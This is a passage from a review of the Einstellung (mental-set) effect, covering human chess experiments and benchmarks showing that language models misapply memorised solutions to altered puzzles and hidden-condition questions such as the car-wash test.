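Bilalić and colleagues adapted the water jar design to chess, where official ratings let researchers measure how much a familiar idea lowers a player's performance. They showed strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One took five moves and used the smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The players had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw the position again with one bishop moved, which left only the three-move mate. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second version.

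| Players | Standard deviations above the average rating | Found the short mate when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
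| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

With the familiar mate on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. Bilalić and colleagues therefore estimate that the familiar idea lowered players' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win a game. The estimate is rough, because each group had only 6 to 11 players and Candidate Masters matched Class C players only in that both groups scored zero. But other chess problems gave similar results.

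Other strong players underestimated the effect. When 12 of them saw both solutions, they predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one.

Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed typically gave up after eight or nine seconds, about as long as the successful players took to find the answer. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked players' eyes during this search. None of the Candidate Masters who saw the position with both solutions found the shorter one. They said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares and pieces involved in the smothered mate, and they spent little time looking at the squares that mattered for the shorter solution.

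Bilalić and colleagues conclude that a familiar pattern directs a player's attention to whatever fits it. The player then finds more reasons to believe in the first idea and mistakes this for an open-minded search. The effect persists after the familiar solution is removed. Experts who had first seen the position with both mates took 78 seconds to solve the version without the familiar mate, while similar players who had never seen the first position took 37 seconds.

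In these positions the smothered mate does win the game, so the players' solution was correct but inefficient. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players on one problem where the familiar move was good but not the best, and three where it was a blunder. When the move was good, 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, no expert chose it, and most of the club players also avoided it. Both groups looked at the familiar move early on but gradually turned their attention elsewhere.

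This suggests that checking works much better when the familiar solution visibly fails. The comparison is imperfect because only one problem had a good familiar move, and it always came before the three in which the familiar move was a blunder. Chess moves are also unusually easy to check because everything that could refute them is on the board, whereas the agent that restarted the contract service could not see the unsaved work.

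### What reduces the errors

Attempts to prevent a mental set have not worked well. In the opening of a 1950 paper, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, Luchins and Luchins called most of their earlier attempts "quite ineffective". Shulman reports that giving people real jars and real water didn't help much either. Even with explicit instructions to find the shortest win, most of the chess players below Grand Master missed it.

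Seeing the method clearly fail once helps more. In Crooks and McNeil's study, 29% of students used the short method on both critical problems before the extinction problem, and 54% did so on the two after it. Time may also matter. In the 1996 report, 1 of 18 students failed the extinction problem when given two and a half minutes per problem, compared with 4 of 18 when given 100 seconds. The groups were small and the students came from two different institutions, but Luchins also found that people under time pressure stuck to the long method more.

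Comparing cases helps at an earlier step, by changing what people learn from them. In 1983 Gick and Holyoak found that people who compared two stories with the same kind of solution, such as the story of the general and the fortress, were more likely to solve the radiation problem without a hint than people who had read only one. Those who described the shared principle well did best. In "Reviving inert knowledge" (2009), Gentner, Loewenstein, Thompson and Forbus showed that comparing two new cases can also help people recall an old one with the same structure.

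This is probably because comparing cases removes the details they do not share. If the agent compares the contract service with a frozen drawing program that holds an unsaved picture, it sets aside the alert and the dashboard and keeps the fact that a restart can destroy something valuable. That description is much more likely to remind the agent of the freezer full of samples than of the image service's harmless restarts.

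But people can also draw a bad principle from a comparison. Comparing two harmless restarts would give the agent the overly broad rule "restart slow services", since neither case shows what would make a restart harmful. To learn that, the agent needs to compare a restart that worked with one that destroyed something.

Knowledge of the field helps too. In the first chess experiment, a rating 100 points lower reduced the odds of finding the shorter mate by a factor of 3.67. Dinsmore et al. (2014) found a lot of negative transfer in a study of problem solving. Prior knowledge predicted success only when the new problem had a different structure from the old one, which is when people most need to notice a difference.

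Some researchers argue that expertise can make people less flexible. *Expertise as mental set* (1998) reports Jennifer Wiley's word-association experiments, in which people who knew more about baseball did worse when that knowledge suggested the wrong answer. In another study, bridge experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the rules, although they still played the changed game better. Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies test people outside their field of expertise, since knowing about baseball is not expertise in word puzzles and a game with new rules is a new game. The objection is fair, but learned solutions also commonly fail when a change takes people just outside their expertise, and knowing the old rules of a game protects players from this only if they also know which moves depend on those rules.

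### What this predicts for other systems

A system that finds solutions by resemblance and then checks them, as MAC/FAC does, should make many of the same errors as people, especially on familiar-looking problems with one changed condition. If training works like practice in this respect, an altered version of a very famous puzzle should mislead a language model more than an altered version of an obscure one.

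The chess results also suggest that asking such a system to double-check will do little good if its first solution determines what it checks. If the system says it has considered alternatives, that is weak evidence that it has, since the chess players sincerely said the same and were wrong. Checks should catch more errors when the failure is visible in the information at hand, as a blunder is on a chessboard. More capable systems should make fewer of these errors, but people who already know the answer may underestimate how many remain.

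These predictions could fail if an AI system works differently from a person. A language model that answers immediately may not check anything and could then make the kind of blunder that every chess expert avoided. A program could also check far more thoroughly than a person, for instance by trying every short combination of the three jars.

Some causes of mental set in people may have no counterpart in a machine. Shulman reviews several experiments in which frustration or threats to self-esteem made people stick more rigidly to a practised method, and Luchins and Luchins point to schooling and trust in authority. It is also unclear what corresponds to practice in a language model. Luchins's students solved five problems in a few minutes, which resembles giving a model five worked examples in its input, while a chess master's years of play are closer to training. Researchers who test language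 models for mental set have to specify which kind of practice they are studying.

Prior exposure to the problems also makes language models harder to test. Crooks and McNeil excluded 16 students who had already heard of the water jar problems. If a language model was trained on a large share of published text, that text very probably included the problems and their solutions, and researchers can't replace the model with one that wasn't exposed to them. A model that solves the original extinction problem may only be reproducing the published answer, so researchers need versions that weren't in its training data.

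## Tests with altered versions of famous puzzles

One way to make an altered version is to take a puzzle that language models have certainly seen (the source) and remove a condition that its stock solution depends on, editing just enough to make the published answer wrong. A model that relies on its memory of the source should then give the old answer to the edited puzzle (the target) instead of working out the new one.

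Some early examples came from internet users. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024) collects several dozen on the code-sharing site GitHub. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and pulling a lever would send it towards someone who is alive. In another, a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage only needs to get the goat across the river, yet every model cpldcpu tried gave the long solution to the original puzzle. cpldcpu compared this to the Einstellung effect in people and remarked that one would expect a computer to be immune.

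A collection of altered puzzles like this one proves that models make the error. It is a poor guide to how often they make it, because collectors keep the puzzles that models get wrong, and it can't show that memory of the original puzzle causes the error.

### Ninety-seven puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known logic puzzles and wrote a trivial version of each, which they call an unpuzzle. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

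The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting either leaves the difference between the numbers of any two colours unchanged or changes it by 3. If every chameleon became maroon, the difference between the numbers of purple and yellow ones would be 0. But the differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach 0 in steps of 3. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, which equals the number of yellow ones. Each purple chameleon can therefore meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings the whole island is maroon.

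Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "no" to the unpuzzle after giving a muddled version of the argument about 3s. OpenAI's o1 answered "yes", but it also used the old argument. It worked out a remainder that stays the same at every meeting, found that an all-maroon island would have the same remainder, and concluded that the chameleons could all become maroon. This kind of argument can show that an ending is impossible, but not that it is reachable. A model can therefore reuse the old solution and still be marked correct.

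Four people checked the answers by hand. They also counted how many answers to the unpuzzles contained assumptions or reasoning steps from the original puzzles.

| Model | Originals solved | Unpuzzles solved | Unpuzzle answers with material from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not counted |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 of 97 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 of 97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | not counted |
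| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 of 97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 59 of 97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 56 of 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 63 of 97 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 of 97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 of 97 |

Every model did worse on the easy versions, by 13 points (o3) to 62 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). The gaps for these two models are smaller in the paper's text than in its table. The annotators did not count carried-over material for o3 and R1 because these models often gave only a final answer.

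The scores do not show how models handle edited puzzles in general, because the writers were instructed to check that large models still failed each unpuzzle and to try another edit if the models solved it. In one example from the instructions, 100 people take turns opening or closing certain lockers in a row of 100, which leaves 10 open. The unpuzzle stops after the second person, who closes every other locker, so 50 are open, but Gemini answered 10 to both versions.

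The hand count is more informative about the cause of the errors. Combined with the accuracy figures, it implies that about four in five of the eight models' wrong answers contained material from the original puzzle. In the most extreme cases, which Malek and colleagues call delirium, the model gave the original solution almost unchanged. This happened in 14 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 97 answers and 40 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

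Some answers mixed the original puzzle with the altered one. In one original, four people and their supplies, 290 kg in all, must cross a river in a boat that holds 100 kg. In the unpuzzle, the boat holds 300 kg, so they can all go at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights and noted that the total was within the limit, but then said the group couldn't all go at once because the boat could only carry 300 kg, and recommended five crossings. Unlike the chess experts, who avoided the familiar move when it was a visible blunder, the model gave a solution that ignored the decisive fact it had already worked out.

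### The same logic in a new setting

Models may score well on the originals only because they remember the answers, so their failures on the unpuzzles might come from weak reasoning rather than the resemblance to the originals. To test this, Malek and colleagues made context-shifted versions of 64 unpuzzles whose answers a program could check, changing the wording and setting but keeping the logic. In one, the chameleons become 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The solution is still to pair off the two equal groups.

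| Model | Unpuzzles solved (64 items) | Context-shifted versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41% | 50% |
| o1 | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 75% | 80% |

All nine models improved, by about 11 points on average. This comparison is the strongest part of the design because, like the test with the frozen drawing program, it can distinguish a lack of skill from the effect of resemblance to a familiar problem.

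The researchers' choice of items probably exaggerates the improvement. They kept unpuzzles that models had failed, but kept a context-shifted version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Even a model that makes mistakes at random would tend to do worse on the first set than on the second. The context-shifted versions were written by o1 and a Gemini Flash model, and other models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also improved, so the selection may not explain everything. But problems that are easy for one model are often easy for others. Choosing both sets without looking at any model's answers would make the experiment cleaner.

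The control also leaves many failures unexplained. On these 64 items, o1 missed 50% of the unpuzzles and 41% of the context-shifted versions, so changing the setting eliminated less than a fifth of its errors. That is hard to reconcile with the hand count, in which most wrong answers contained material from the original. Perhaps the new setting didn't remove all of the resemblance, since fans who change sides in pairs are still a lot like the chameleons in the original puzzle.

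### Where the reasoning breaks

In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 familiar puzzles, altering numbers or constraints so that the answer changed. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

The study also sorted the steps of models' reasoning by whether the premise and the conclusion were right. A "deductive failure" draws a wrong conclusion from a right premise, a "compounded failure" gets both wrong, and "fortuitous correctness" reaches a right conclusion from a wrong premise. The other steps are sound or only restate a clue. Across five open models, roughly half the steps were sound and 25 to 35% were deductive or compounded failures. Faulty premises commonly gave too little evidence for the conclusion, relied on assumptions that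 the clues didn't support, or distorted the clues.

These categories classify mistakes by where an argument goes wrong, so they don't distinguish an assumption carried over from the original puzzle from one the model made up. The hand count in the Unpuzzles study is cruder but measures more directly whether the model misapplied a solution.

### Riddles without the trick

Many riddles rely on an unusual reading of an ordinary word. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, rewrote 30 riddles so that the ordinary reading works. In the new version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, three days after he arrived, so "Friday" can mean the day.

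Nine models answered the real and altered versions of the riddles ten times each, without extended reasoning. They were asked for one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation. In addition, 100 adults at Princeton University answered six items each. The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The people did better on the altered riddles, averaging 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the real ones. When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time.

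The researchers then measured how well each model had memorized the original riddles by giving it the first 40% of each riddle's words and asking it to continue the text exactly.

| | Real riddles continued almost word for word | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
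| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models that could continue more riddles also solved more of the original versions, with a rank correlation of 0.88. For individual riddles, when a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the original, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. Remembering a riddle helped with the original but hurt with the altered version, much as familiar story lines did in Ross's probability problems. This also fits the prediction that fame makes an altered puzzle more misleading.

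Memorization alone doesn't determine whether a model solves the altered riddles, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro continued the same share of riddles almost word for word, but Opus solved 34.6% of the altered versions and Gemini solved 86.0%. Stronger models don't always do better, either. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse on the altered riddles than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company.

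### The typing-error objection

A person given a famous puzzle with one number changed might reasonably assume the change was a mistake and answer the usual version. A model that does the same is guessing what the user meant, which is different from misapplying a solution.

The wording of some altered puzzles makes it easy to assume that the original was intended. In one well-known puzzle, three ants stand on the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if they all go the same way round, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. A variant in the Phantom Recall set has all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which makes a collision impossible. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, and one answer included a note that the phrase was taken to mean picking a direction at random.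 Many people would read such an odd phrase the same way.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, call this pattern "input distrust" and list it as one of three ways models override the wording of a question. One of their examples includes an explicit statement that the problem is not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

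The context-shifted control doesn't resolve this objection. A model can only "correct" a puzzle if it recognises the original, so moving the chameleons to a football ground prevents mistaken corrections as well as misapplied solutions. The memory result in *The Riddle Riddle* has the same problem, because a model that knows a riddle better is also better able to notice that its wording has changed.

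A more direct test is to tell the model that the question contains no typing errors and that it must follow the wording. Jang and colleagues tried three versions of this notice on one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with two sets of altered mathematics problems.

| Source of the problems | Altered, no notice | Altered, with a notice | Original, no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (a US school competition) | 29.6% | 36.0 to 42.7% | 72.8% |
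| MATH500 (a standard test set) | 30.6% | 32.0 to 40.5% | 85.5% |

Even the best notice closed less than a third of the gap on the first set and less than a fifth on the second. If the model believed the notice, then mistaking the changes for typing errors explains only a minority of these failures. But the sets had only 34 and 50 problems, and the result may not carry over to famous puzzles, whose original versions are much better known.

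A changed digit could be a typing error, but someone who meant to write that one of 12 coins is counterfeit is unlikely to write that all of them are. If models were mostly correcting typing errors, they should fail far more often on small edits than on rewritten clauses, and researchers could check this with the existing puzzles. Claude's answer about the boat doesn't look like a correction either, because Claude accepted the 300 kg limit and then reasoned as if 290 kg were too much.

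When a typing error is likely, the answer can still include the model's assumption or cover both versions of the puzzle. Otherwise, a user who meant exactly what they wrote gets the wrong answer with no warning.

### Ambiguous questions and human mistakes

A model may also lose marks for a sensible answer that the test's designers didn't think of. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a variant whenever a model gave a valid answer they hadn't intended, and narrowed 43 open questions. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but found that several riddles had other good answers. They accepted these in their main analysis, and all nine models still did worse on the altered versions.

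The human scores are the best check on whether the altered riddles were ambiguous. People answered about four in five correctly, and they should have had more trouble if the riddles were badly worded. Malek and colleagues report no comparable figure for the unpuzzles, so the main evidence that people find those obvious is that they seem obvious when read.

The human scores are weaker evidence that people resist this kind of error. Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from people who already knew the riddle. That was sensible for measuring how hard the riddles are, but it meant comparing models that had seen many of the riddles with people who hadn't. Those people resemble Luchins's control group, which skipped the practice problems and hardly ever failed the extinction problem. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles by heart, some of whom would probably give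 the original answers to the altered versions.

Models may also fail some altered puzzles because their accuracy varies widely when the numbers change. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has a certain number of brothers and sisters. The answer is always one more than Alice's number of sisters. Yet GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. Models reliably answered control questions with the same opening, such as how many siblings Alice has, so they could read the sentence and add the numbers. The result from a single edited puzzle is therefore weak evidence, because changing 13 to 15 might affect a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the famous answer. Averages over many puzzles are stronger evidence,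 especially when the wrong answers match the original solutions.

### Longer reasoning and newer models

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which should give them a chance to notice the edit. This seemed to help in the two earlier puzzle studies. On the Phantom Recall variants, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. But these are different models, so something other than the reasoning may explain the gap.

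Jang and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, using 80 simplified items based on ten classic puzzles. Reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 67.7% to 37.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73.3% to 52.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way. Another model checked the opening of each answer and judged that Qwen3-32B had taken in the puzzle's conditions 96% of the time, so careless reading was not the main cause. When one question described a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile, a reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility, which let it produce the famous Fibonacci sequence of growing rabbit numbers.

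More recently, *TuringSpace* (2026), published in November, found signs of the same thing when testing models on interactive visual puzzles like those that websites use to keep out bots. Models often assumed that a puzzle worked the way such puzzles usually do, although nothing on the screen indicated this. They switched to the correct belief in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed the puzzle could no longer be solved. Assumptions based on past puzzles appeared in 41% of the shortest quarter of reasoning traces and 85% of the longest quarter. Longer reasoning may cause more of these errors, but harder puzzles may also cause both longer reasoning and more errors.

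The 2025 scores come from models that have since been replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often the best models of late 2026 fail on altered puzzles. The closest recent evidence comes from SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning that includes trick questions. It has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. On the official leaderboard, o1 scored 40.1%, o3 53.1% and Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in late 2025, 76.4%. A later summary by Tabbit gives 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Both scores are slightly above the human average of 83.7%, which is based on only nine people.

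Models that score higher on SimpleBench have also tended to do better on the unpuzzles, although SimpleBench is not mainly a test of altered puzzles. Its public questions do include a version of the truth-teller and liar puzzle in which both sisters lie. Nine models appear in both sets of results, some in slightly different versions, and the rank correlation between their scores is about 0.86. The newest models therefore probably fall for far fewer unpuzzles than those of 2025 did. How many fewer is uncertain, partly because Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, still missed about two-thirds of the altered riddles when it had to answer without extended reasoning.

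Rerunning the old tests wouldn't fully settle whether newer models read the puzzles carefully, because the altered versions have been online for a year or more and the models may have learned those answers too. This can happen easily. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on problems like the one about Alice, its accuracy went from zero to high. A model that now chooses not to divert the trolley to save people who are already dead may be reading the question carefully, or it may have learned a second stock answer. To tell the difference, researchers need to test models on unpublished edits, including some that change the altered puzzle back.

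## Everyday questions with a hidden condition

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four AI chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question spread quickly, and Wunderlich tested 53 models on it for Opper, a company that sells access to models, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On the first try, 42 of the 53 recommended walking. In ten more runs per model, only five recommended driving every time, and 33 never did.

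The reasons given in the wrong answers were mostly that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. These are good reasons to walk on most short trips, because usually only the person has to arrive. A trip to a car wash looks similar but doesn't meet this condition, because the car has to arrive too.

The error differs from those on altered puzzles in two ways. First, it comes from a pattern common in ordinary advice, so there is no famous original that a model could think the user had mistyped. Second, the decisive fact is missing from the question. The user doesn't say where the car is or that it has to move, just as nobody told the agent in the invented example that the contract service held unsaved work.

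People miss the condition too. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the same two answers on a survey platform, 71.5% chose driving. More than a quarter got it wrong, though respondents probably gave the question little thought.

A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, first recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them pollutes more than the drive. It repeated this argument in all ten later runs but recommended walking each time.

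### How distance affects the answer

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how the short distance and the hidden condition combine in seven models with publicly available weights. They made each model answer immediately and compared the probabilities it gave to "walk" and "drive". Their score is the natural logarithm of the first probability minus that of the second. A positive score means "walk" was more probable, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "walk" over "drive" by about 2.7.

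Researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a coffee shop, where the right answer does depend on distance. The car has to be at the car wash however far away it is, so if that condition governed the choice, the car wash score would stay at about the same level below zero. The coffee shop score would start above zero and fall as the distance grew.

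Both scores fell in much the same way in all seven models, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. In each model, the car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount, which ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 points across models. The condition thus acted as one more reason to drive, and a short enough distance could outweigh it. Results were similar for a petrol station and a tyre shop.

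| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First favours driving to coffee shop | First favours driving to car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | not within 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's scores correspond to odds of walking of about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and 130 to 1 for the car wash. The condition cut the odds by a factor of 33, far too little to make it favour driving. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving to the car wash at 100 metres, although the condition cut its odds of walking by a factor of only 20. It got the right answer because it had barely favoured walking to begin with, even for coffee 10 metres away.

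A model's curve can slope even when its advice is right. Someone who knows that the car has to be at the car wash might still feel surer about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres. The advice is right as long as the score stays below zero, but for six of the seven models it didn't. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service needed, the curves again had similar shapes, but the condition was strong enough that five of six models chose correctly at every price.

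These scores also only imperfectly predict what a model would recommend in a written answer. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which it would be unlikely to suggest in a conversation. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash in all six phrasings that Li and colleagues used, but it recommended driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, which asked for reasoning as well as a choice.

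### Which conditions models miss

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to see how common the problem is in written answers. Of these, 142 are basic questions in which an attractive option, such as the nearest or cheapest one, fails because of an unstated condition. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and another model graded the answers. Average accuracy was 84.2%, but it depended heavily on the kind of condition.

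| Kind of condition | Example of what goes wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car isn't at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car can't be driven on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest kind of condition for 12 of the 14 models, with scores from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One possible reason is that the other conditions often concern something the question draws attention to, such as the flat tyre, whereas a question about walking or driving is mainly about how the person will travel.

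Stronger misleading cues also lower accuracy when models write out their answers. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions, which had the same right answer but cues of different strength. In one scenario, the car wash was 50 metres away, a ten-minute walk away or about two miles away. Average accuracy across the 19 scenarios rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest.

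*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found the same weakness with different questions, such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairs. Eight models averaged 40.0% on questions of this type, tied for the lowest of 20 categories. They averaged 60.8% on questions where the obvious tool is broken, such as whether to look up troubleshooting steps online when the internet connection is down.

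BrainBench is less informative about whether longer reasoning helps. On the presence questions, extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. But each category has only five questions, and the reported totals imply that each question was run three times, so the changes amount to two more right answers out of 15 for GPT-5.4 and one fewer for Claude.

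Agents can look for facts that a chatbot has to infer, but they still often fail to meet unstated requirements. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave 16 models simple-looking requests in simulated settings where an agent could discover these requirements by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The requirements included privacy and accessibility as well as practical conditions, so not every failure was a misapplied solution.

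### When the condition no longer applies

A model could get every car wash question right by always recommending driving. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card would reveal this, because buying a gift card doesn't require the car. HOB includes rewritten questions of this kind, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them than on the originals. But the rewrites often changed much more than the condition, so Li and colleagues built a more careful test called CORE-100.

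CORE-100 consists of 100 minimal pairs, each made up of two versions of a scenario that differ in one fact. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right choice because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch. Five people judged each version of the 141 candidate scenarios. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They settled on the scenarios before showing them to any of the models they tested. Ten models then answered each version seven times, choosing between two options each time.

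For each model, pA is how often it chose the cautious action, the one that satisfies the condition, when the condition applied. pR is how often it chose the same action after the condition had been removed. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

A model that always responds correctly to the condition scores 1. One that always chooses the cautious action scores 0, as does one that never chooses it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions, puts this on a more familiar scale:

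balanced accuracy = (1 + S) / 2

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time the condition applied, but also 18% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. GPT-5.4's selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.81. On a test with only questions where the condition applies, the two models would have scored 100% and 92%, overstating their balanced accuracy by 9 and 11 points.

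| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | pA on presence questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
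| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | not reported |

Li and colleagues calculated selectivity before rounding, so some rows look slightly inconsistent. All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed real ones, so a one-sided test would have overstated every model's balanced accuracy. It would also have changed the ranking, since Claude Opus 4.6 comes first when only pA counts but fourth in balanced accuracy.

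However, selectivity doesn't reflect the different consequences of the two errors. Someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed, so the walk is a misapplied solution. Driving there for a gift card is only inefficient, like Luchins's long method on a critical problem, because the person still gets the card. A user who mainly wants to avoid outright failures might therefore reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1, despite Opus's lower selectivity.

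Outright failures were mostly limited to presence questions. Across the ten models, pA was 0.73 for these and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other four kinds. All of GPT-5.4's misses came from the 16 presence scenarios. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

The human raters' selectivity of 0.867 is higher than every model's except DeepSeek V4 Pro's. But this comparison favours people, because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test. At least four of five raters had to agree on each version, so the raters' pA could not fall below 0.8 on any scenario and their pR could not rise above 0.2. Their selectivity would therefore have been at least 0.6 whatever the questions were, while the models had no guaranteed minimum. The raters were also trained and paid, and the survey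 result for the car wash question suggests that people in a hurry would do worse. A fair comparison would need raters who had no part in choosing the scenarios.

The choice of grader can also distort the results. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model a description of each pair's condition, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to questions where the condition no longer applied. Without the description, it made no mistakes. The main CORE-100 results avoid this problem because a simple program read each model's choice.

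### Prompts that seem to help

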